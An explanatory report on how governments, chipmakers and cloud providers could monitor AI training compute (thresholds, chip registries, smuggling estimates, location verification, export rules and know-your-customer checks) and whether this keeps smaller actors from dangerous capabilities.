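# Distributed monitoring of dangerous AI capabilities, and whether it can keep smaller actors from the frontier

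## What would be monitored, and by whom

In distributed monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI), several independent parties each observe part of AI development, and no single body sees or controls all of it. In most proposals the parties are chipmakers, cloud companies, evaluators, employees of AI developers, outside researchers and states. They would look for signs that someone is building, or already has, a model able to cause severe harm, for example by giving substantial help with a biological weapon. The proposals rely on the fact that the most capable models have so far needed thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can make.

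The leading developers are few and hard to overlook. Smaller actors, meaning companies, groups or states with much less computing power than the leaders, are harder to monitor. A system that keeps them away from the most advanced models of the day might still fail to keep them away from dangerous ones.

### What goes in and what comes out

Monitors can track a model's capabilities, a few of which are dangerous, or its inputs, chiefly the computing power ("compute") used to train or run it. Evaluators can test for dangerous capabilities directly, but only once the model exists and its developer gives them access. Compute can be monitored earlier, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before it begins, and other people can observe the chips in use during the run.

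A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, chips process an enormous amount of text or other data and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, more specialised set of data, usually at a fraction of the cost, to fit the model to a task or change how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, when chips compute an answer without changing the parameters. Across the industry, inference takes more compute than training because so many people use each model, but one training run needs far more than one answer, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips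 to train and only a few to run. Monitoring therefore emphasises training, also because anyone who obtains a copy of the finished parameters can use them on equipment too small to stand out.

The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For standard language models a simple estimate of the total is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six comes from counting. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice that, another 4. Llama 3.1-405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024 as an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and modify), has 405 billion parameters,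 and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Inference needs only 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token for Llama. Training Llama therefore took as much arithmetic as generating about 47 trillion tokens.

An outsider who knows neither N nor D can get a similar figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16,000 of them would need about ten weeks for a run the size of Llama's. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates based on the hardware or the model's design if they are accurate to within 30 percent. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds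 in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's worked examples, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same as 6ND gives.

Compute helps predict capability because of the scaling laws, an observed pattern in which a model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as developers increase model size, data and compute together. Particular abilities are less predictable and sometimes appear abruptly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, still rates compute as the best available proxy before a model's release. A third party such as a cloud company may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so rules based on it fall on the developers with the most money.

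They also warn that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Newer models owe much of their ability to longer reasoning at inference, data generated by other models and practice against themselves, which the size of the main training run reflects poorly. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that a growing share of progress comes from outside the model, through extra inference, better tools or access to restricted data. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B, which has only four billion parameters, performed better than its training compute alone would have suggested, on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, once researchers applied a new way of using more compute on each answer.

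### Why compute and not something else

Data, algorithms and skilled people also matter to AI, and a regulator could in principle track any of them. Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons for tracking compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on how parties could check claims about advanced AI, gives the same four.

Compute is detectable because a large training run fills a building with chips and draws a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a 20,000-chip Amazon cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it and a chip busy with one job cannot do another, whereas a published algorithm remains available to everyone. It is quantifiable, since a monitor can count chips and look up their speed, memory and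 bandwidth, while no comparable measure exists for talent. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with single companies dominating several of the steps.

All this holds best for large amounts of compute in known places. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Even when a data centre is found, its chips may be doing something else, since most data centres also handle work unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues rated the ingredients of training, and the finished model, on the same four properties. Compute rated high on all four, while the trained model rated low on detectability and quantifiability, which is the practical reason to catch a dangerous training run before it ends.

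### Training thresholds in law

Lawmakers have written compute into rules as training thresholds, amounts of training compute above which duties apply to a model or its developer. An American executive order set one in October 2023 that no publicly known model had then reached. The EU's threshold is lower, and models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that does. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds a revenue threshold and reserves the heavier duties for developers that exceed both.

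| Measure | Training threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The developer notifies the federal government of the training run and shares the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks, evaluates the model, mitigates systemic risks, reports serious incidents and protects the model against theft | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
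| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Every developer above the line publishes a transparency report and reports critical safety incidents to the state. Those with revenue over $500 million also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |

A federal order of December 2025, which seeks one national AI policy, threatens California's act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The state still published recommendations for further legislation in November 2026, including ongoing oversight of developers, as Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

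Training Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European threshold but well under half the Californian one. A model's total also depends on what the developer has to count. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even discarded samples. It need not include the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A smaller actor can therefore gain capabilities from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and declare only its own modest run. Fine-tuning leaves a similar gap, because someone who modifies an existing model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

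The general thresholds all target frontier capability, meaning what the most capable models can do at a given date. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds this way, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. The Commission can designate models below its threshold, but only if they match the most advanced ones. California's legislators acknowledged the limitation in their act's findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require additional legislation. The act also requires a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to keep them at the frontier. If the frontier keeps rising, those reviews will move the threshold further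 above what smaller actors can train. In the table, only the American figure for biological data targeted a particular danger, and it lapsed when the order was revoked.

### Who could monitor

A threshold is of little use unless someone notices that a developer has crossed it. The 2023 order had a registration threshold as well, a size above which the owner of a computing site had to declare it: 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre. A site just under that size, running at 40 percent of its top speed, would pass 10^26 operations in about four weeks. For a run on such a site the government would have depended largely on the developer's own notice. The European and Californian rules also start from what developers report about themselves, and several other parties are in a position to check:

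- Chipmakers and their suppliers know how many AI chips leave the factory and who buys them.
- Cloud companies and data-centre operators know which customer uses how many chips, and for how long. Most AI development runs on rented chips, so a know-your-customer check, a duty to establish who a customer is and what the purchase is for, would reach most developers.
- Employees see plans and unreleased models that nobody outside the company sees. SB 53 protects those who disclose catastrophic risks from retaliation.
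- Evaluators test models, and auditors examine a company's procedures. California passed laws in September 2026 that will make AI auditors register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although no developer has to hire one.
- Outside researchers, business customers and the public see models after release. In the EU, companies that build on a model can lodge a complaint against its provider, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission. In California anyone can report a critical safety incident.
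- States have satellite images, intelligence services and, where a treaty allows it, inspectors.

These parties could be organized in three ways. In the first, a single central inspector would do the checking, with legal powers to demand information and enter premises. The EU's AI Office partly resembles this, since the Commission can request documents, evaluate models and have a model recalled from the market. Responsibility is clear, but the inspector knows only what its own staff find out, and if it is short of money or under political pressure, nobody else has the evidence.

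Alternatively, many monitors could report to one body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies verify the notice before providing access to the chips. The benefit comes from comparing reports. If a cloud company sees a very large job that the developer hasn't announced, the discrepancy is a reason to investigate, and a developer who wants to hide a run has to deceive or recruit the cloud company too. The weak point is the central body, which may receive good evidence and not act on it.

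Monitors could also check one another, with no body above them. This arrangement would suit rival states, since neither would accept an inspector that the other controlled. Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint on AI depends on mutual checks of this kind, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests using power meters that detect tampering, test software that both sides can read while each side's data stays private, and data centres that rivals build and guard jointly. Proving that a state has no hidden chips remains hard, since even a government with none may refuse to open a military site to show it.

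Distributed monitoring here covers the arrangements with and without a common body. The two depend on different parties being trustworthy, so different failures matter in each.

### Decentralised training is a different thing

In distributed monitoring, many parties share the work of watching for dangerous AI capabilities. This is different from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute computers to train one model and nobody owns all the hardware. Multi-site training, in which a large company coordinates the training of one model across several distant sites, is easier to oversee than decentralised training because one organisation is responsible for it.

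*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation, made an early case for extending oversight to decentralised compute. This covers both online marketplaces, where owners rent out spare chips to strangers, and models whose parts train on separate sites. Both were small at the time. Akash, one of the marketplaces, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-tier AI company might own 5,400. Kembery was concerned about how they could develop. A marketplace that attracts customers by not vetting them is unlikely to start checking their identities, and the authorities might have to act against 256 separate owners to stop a model from training across 256 sites.

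Kembery proposed letting users rent a certain amount of compute through an ordinary account. Beyond that, they would have to identify themselves or say what the compute was for, and authorities might shut down marketplaces that refused to comply. Under the proposal, regulators should leave the platforms alone if research showed that the compute on offer gave malicious users no real help, as Kembery thought might be true in 2024. Kembery concedes that customers who value privacy can move to another marketplace. And if a device as powerful as a smartphone were ever enough to produce dangerous capabilities, regulators would have to oversee almost every device in the world.

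In the dissertation, Kembery also questions the word "frontier" and prefers the image of a high water mark, because older and smaller models below it do not go away and users can later improve them with new techniques. An actor may therefore end up with something dangerous without ever catching up with the leaders.

### Two conditions and two questions

Barnett states two conditions under which training thresholds work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters to train, and models that developers can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Write U for the largest training run that anyone could carry out unobserved, T for the legal threshold, and D for the smallest run that produces a dangerous model. The conditions then come to

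U < T ≤ D

Smuggled chips and decentralised training raise U, and better algorithms lower D. Legislators control only T, and lowering it means monitoring smaller clusters, which costs more and intrudes further on privacy. If D fell to or below U, no value of T would satisfy both conditions.

That expression does not include the frontier. Let F be the compute behind the leading models of the day. F has risen for more than a decade as the leaders have bought more chips, while D falls. If monitors held U constant for ten years, a smaller actor training in secret would fall further behind the leaders each year but also get closer to D. This comparison understates the monitors' difficulty because it leaves out actors who steal, download or distil a model.

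A monitoring system can do well at one of two tasks and badly at the other. The first is to keep smaller actors from the frontier of the day, and the second is to keep them from a fixed dangerous capability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, in the years after the leaders have passed it.

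## Tracking chips from factory to data centre

How large a training run someone could hide depends on how many AI chips they can collect without a monitor noticing. Governments could limit that number by tracking every chip from the factory onwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying on this more than on searches for secret data centres. A covert site may be hard to find, and multi-site training lets several modest sites replace a large one. All advanced chips pass through a narrow supply chain, and companies along it already keep much of the information a tracking system would need.

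### Who already holds records

Chip production starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML also maintains the machines it sells, so its service records show which factories could make advanced chips.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the dies fast enough to keep them busy. TSMC then joins the dies and memory in one package. The four leading American chip designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that in the second half of 2025 these four used nearly all the world's HBM and more than 80 percent of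 TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 11 percent of the most advanced logic wafers. Most of the other wafers went into products such as phones and personal computers.

An auditor would therefore learn more from memory and packaging than from wafers. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, so 8,000 stacks should yield about 1,000 chips, minus a few defective ones. Any other mismatch between the memory makers' deliveries and the designer's sales would need an explanation.

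Chip designers know how many chips they ordered and who bought them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of all AI computing power. Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Google's chips were easy to follow until 2026 because Google was their only direct customer. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into machines and ship them to buyers. Nvidia's own records may not show where those chips went, but the server makers' shipping records do.

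A few companies own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is based on customs records and domestic production, puts about 72 percent of the compute made since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Smuggling may explain part of the gap between the two Chinese figures, but the methods also differ.

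Inventories from five companies would therefore cover seven tenths of the total. Smaller cloud companies, AI developers, universities and states hold the rest, and a smaller actor would probably look for chips among them.

Records are much sparser once a chip is resold. There is no common register of resales. In China, where trading in chips under American export controls is legal, reporters in 2024 found more than 70 distributors offering them. Scrapping is recorded even less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, does not subtract retired chips from its totals. This makes little difference for now, because chips last several years and most of the world's stock is less than two years old. Poor records of scrapping would matter more in a registry, because an owner could declare a working chip scrapped and then sell it.

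### The registry as a balance

A registry would give every chip a serial number at the factory and list its owner and location, with a new entry for each sale, move and retirement. Whoever ran it could then calculate

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips registered − chips verifiably retired

A retirement is verifiable if, for example, an inspector or trusted recycler watched the chip being destroyed. The registry's operator would repeat the sum for each owner and each country, because a worldwide total would not show where the missing chips are.

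Nvidia has in effect done this calculation for one customer. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports, unaccounted for. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

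A gap like this can also include clerical errors, chips in warehouses and broken chips discarded without a report, so it does not prove smuggling. Delivery delays alone could exceed all the other causes combined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same rated speed. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, only about 16 million were running. A registry that first recorded chips when a data centre switched them on would have begun with a gap of 4 million, or 20 percent, so registration has to start at the factory.

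Outsiders cannot estimate chip numbers precisely enough to detect a shortfall of one or two percent. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the manufacturers' own counts would be essential.

Suppose that a registry covered the 20 million H100-equivalents and accounted for all but 1.5 percent of them. The missing chips would amount to 300,000. If one actor held them all and ran them for 100 days at 30 percent of their top speed, they could perform

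300,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 20 times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B and almost eight times California's threshold. It could be higher, because the figure of 10^15 operations a second is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 runs about twice as fast on the 8-bit numbers that large developers now often use. The gap looks smaller next to the chips available to the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers it compares, had about 615,000.

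### How many chips go missing now

The best evidence on how many chips are diverted from the supply chain comes from smuggling into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. So without a registry, smuggling to a single country probably already diverted twice the 1.5 percent assumed in the example above. Only the low end of the range is close to that share.

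Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. On the export side, its researchers added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for undiscovered cases. They guessed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the total, most likely about a quarter, which gave an estimate of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of resellers by the chips each one might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

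Two other estimates are of similar size. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

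Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, but it does not show which chips were in the servers.

Two cases dominate the export-side count. American prosecutors accuse several people at Supermicro of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment states only that $510 million worth arrived. Megaspeed's missing chips add about 111,000, and the company is under criminal investigation in the United States. Most of the evidence in both cases has not been tested in court. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU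 exports* reported that Nvidia denied knowing of the Supermicro scheme. As late as October 2026, Nvidia described known diversion as insignificant.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The suppliers bundled the chips into larger contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are far smaller than those in the two big cases, but restricted chips evidently reach China in small lots too. Most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, so a buyer without such connections might find the chips harder to get.

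### What a smaller actor could do with its share

No single smaller actor is likely to end up with all the missing chips. They go to many buyers, who compete for them and often pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One Chinese reseller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The chips are also of different generations, and some sit in servers that lack the fast connections needed to train a large model. The table assumes, as before, that chips run for 100 days at 30 percent of top speed.

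| H100-equivalents held | What the number corresponds to | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | A typical order described by one Chinese reseller | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10,000 | The third-largest alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 111,000 | The chips missing at Megaspeed | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 300,000 | 1.5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
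| 660,000 | Epoch AI's middle estimate of chips smuggled to China | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

An actor with 300 chips is far from the frontier and well below the European threshold. But those chips could perform almost eight times the 10^23 operations at which the revoked American order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data. A registry could therefore keep smaller actors from the frontier and still miss the purchases that matter for a particular danger. To catch those purchases, it would have to track quantities of a few hundred chips, and at that scale smuggling is hard to distinguish from clerical error.

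The second task gets harder over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of total AI computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 12 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025 would have become about 31 million by mid-2026, and a gap of 1.5 percent would have grown from 180,000 to about 470,000. To keep the gap to 300,000, the registry would have had to account for more than 99 percent of all chips by mid-2026, and more than 99.6 percent after another year of such growth.

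If the percentage of chips that go missing stays the same, the missing chips do not become more important relative to what the leaders have. They may even become less important, since OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025. For reaching a fixed dangerous capability, however, the absolute number of missing chips matters, and that number rises while better algorithms reduce the compute required.

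Chips sold before a registry begins pose a similar problem. If a registry had started in mid-2026 and the stock kept growing at the same rate, the older chips would make up only about 15 percent of the total after two years. But all 31 million H100-equivalents would still exist, except those that had worn out, and the registry would have to reconstruct the sales histories of many of them from old invoices.

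### Checking where a chip is

A registry entry is only as reliable as the evidence that the chip is where its owner says it is. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could start doing this immediately, but inspectors need physical access, which a company or a rival state may refuse.

The alternative is to measure how quickly a chip answers a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual proposal, in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

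greatest possible distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A chip that replies to a server after one millisecond is within 100 kilometres of it. Using several servers narrows the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

The check is hard to cheat because an operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur when they are really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would need at least 25 milliseconds, however good the connection. Most errors make a correctly declared chip seem further away than it is, because cables do not follow straight lines and equipment along the route adds delay. If landmarks are close enough, the method can usually identify the country a chip is in, but not the building, and it is less reliable near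 borders.

This assumes that the reply comes from the chip itself. The chip proves its identity by signing the message with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark, which would answer on time while the chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and expect chips will need better protection against tampering.

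Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chip protection would not have to be perfect as long as tampering left visible traces, as it does on the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Someone would still have to look at the chip to see those traces, so remote checks would reduce the number of inspections without replacing them.

The method requires a chip that can sign statements about its identity. Researchers have demonstrated it with Nvidia's H100, and newer Nvidia chips have the same ability. For chips that lack it, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor. A disconnected chip cannot respond. A registry could count it as missing after some days without a response, which would raise the alarm but not reveal where the chip had gone.

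### American export rules

The United States already has a partial form of chip tracking in its export controls. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Ansari points out that the controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. The US government has relied partly on other governments for this. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

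A January 2026 rule loosened the controls. The Commerce Department now considers licences case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and licences require checks on the customer. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips to China. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so that many chips would provide more compute than Epoch AI's middle estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025. Licensed chips are easier to register because the government knows who first bought them, but their owners can still resell them. Few may actually be exported, as Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

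Other measures have since become stricter. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It has also issued rules on remote chip rental, which lets customers use chips that stay in another country.

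The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would come closest to a registry. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that companies could comply through site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip. Declarations are the weakest option, since a smuggler who falsifies shipping papers can also sign a false statement. Signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September 2026 that they would also be the cheapest.

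Chipmakers have disputed that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

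The bill is not yet law. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both chambers still have to pass the package, as they have done every year for half a century. The law would help the government locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

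Nvidia has begun tracking some chips before the law requires it. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where.

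The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will ship another 5.9 million in 2026. If the number covered is not much higher than 100,000, it is about one percent of two years' sales. The software's value also depends on which customers have to use it. Supermicro's alleged buyer was a front company rather than an established cloud provider, and such a buyer would not have to use the software unless Nvidia required it for every customer.

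### Chips made in China

A registry based on American designers and their suppliers would not include chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest of these companies, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents estimated for Nvidia, but more than the middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

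China could keep its own registry and share the totals, perhaps backed by inspections. If it refused, others would have to estimate its production from its inputs, as Epoch AI has done for Huawei. Huawei has little access to HBM, so the amount that Chinese companies make, stockpile or smuggle limits how many chips it can build. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as its entire domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

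Half the chips that Huawei plans to ship in 2026 are of a model that probably uses slower, more ordinary memory, so an auditor counting HBM would miss them. Huawei's total production is also uncertain. At the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate, it would be 6 percent of Nvidia's instead of 4. Given Nvidia's expected output, that difference is roughly half a million H100-equivalents, which is more than the entire gap of 300,000 in the worked example. A worldwide balance without Chinese cooperation would therefore be too imprecise to find a hidden cluster of ordinary size, although a balance limited to American-designed chips could still work.

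This uncertainty matters less for the race at the frontier. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and no plausible error in the production estimate would close the gap in total compute.

Reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability does not require the latest chips. Huawei's most powerful current chip is about half as fast as an H100, so some 32,000 of them, roughly 2 percent of Huawei's production for 2026, could in theory repeat a training run the size of Llama 3.1-405B's in about ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently. For now, a smaller actor outside China would have to obtain the chips, but if Huawei began exporting them in large numbers, companies and states could build clusters of that size without buying anything that an American registry covers.

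## Cloud providers as monitors of their customers

A smaller actor can rent chips from a cloud company, as most AI developers do, and the company will then know about the customer before a regulator does. The provider also keeps control of the hardware, so it can cut off access at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases a proposal on this difference, borrowing the know-your-customer checks that banks use to combat money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea further, with providers keeping records, verifying what customers do and sometimes enforcing the rules themselves.

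### From sign-up to shut-off

The provider would first establish who the customer is. A company that wants a large amount of compute would give its registered address and the names of its directors and real owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 percent of it or exercises substantial control. The provider would check the answers against government registries and ask what the compute is for and whether the customer plans to sublet it. The ownership questions matter most, because a company under sanctions can rent through a subsidiary with a clean record. American bank regulators have had the same problem with shell companies.

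These checks would apply only above a certain amount of use. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can add up a customer's compute without looking at its data. An H100 running at 30 percent of its top speed performs about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. At that rate, a customer reaches the European training threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 9 million chip-hours, or 100 days on about 3,900 chips. The provider may not know how efficiently the customer uses the chips, so to be safe it could assume full speed and start the checks at 2.8 million chip-hours. It would also need to keep a running total for each customer, since some spread their compute over several purchases.

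Egan and Heim propose that the government define high-risk profiles and that providers report matching customers to an authority. Warning signs could include a sanctions listing, close ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

The provider's last step is to refuse or suspend the customer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring providers to turn away any unverified customer above the threshold and having regulators inspect the providers' logs to make sure they do. Some inspection of this kind is probably necessary. American banks largely ignored their own reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

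Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold for checks at about the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. This would have covered only a handful of developers. They accepted that it would miss less advanced models that could help with biological or chemical weapons. A threshold low enough to catch those models would produce too many reports to be useful. The American threshold for biological models, since revoked, was 10^23 operations, which takes only about 93,000 chip-hours.

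### What the law requires

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several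 that share work as one system. The rule also covers chips already installed if the operator later starts using them for these companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

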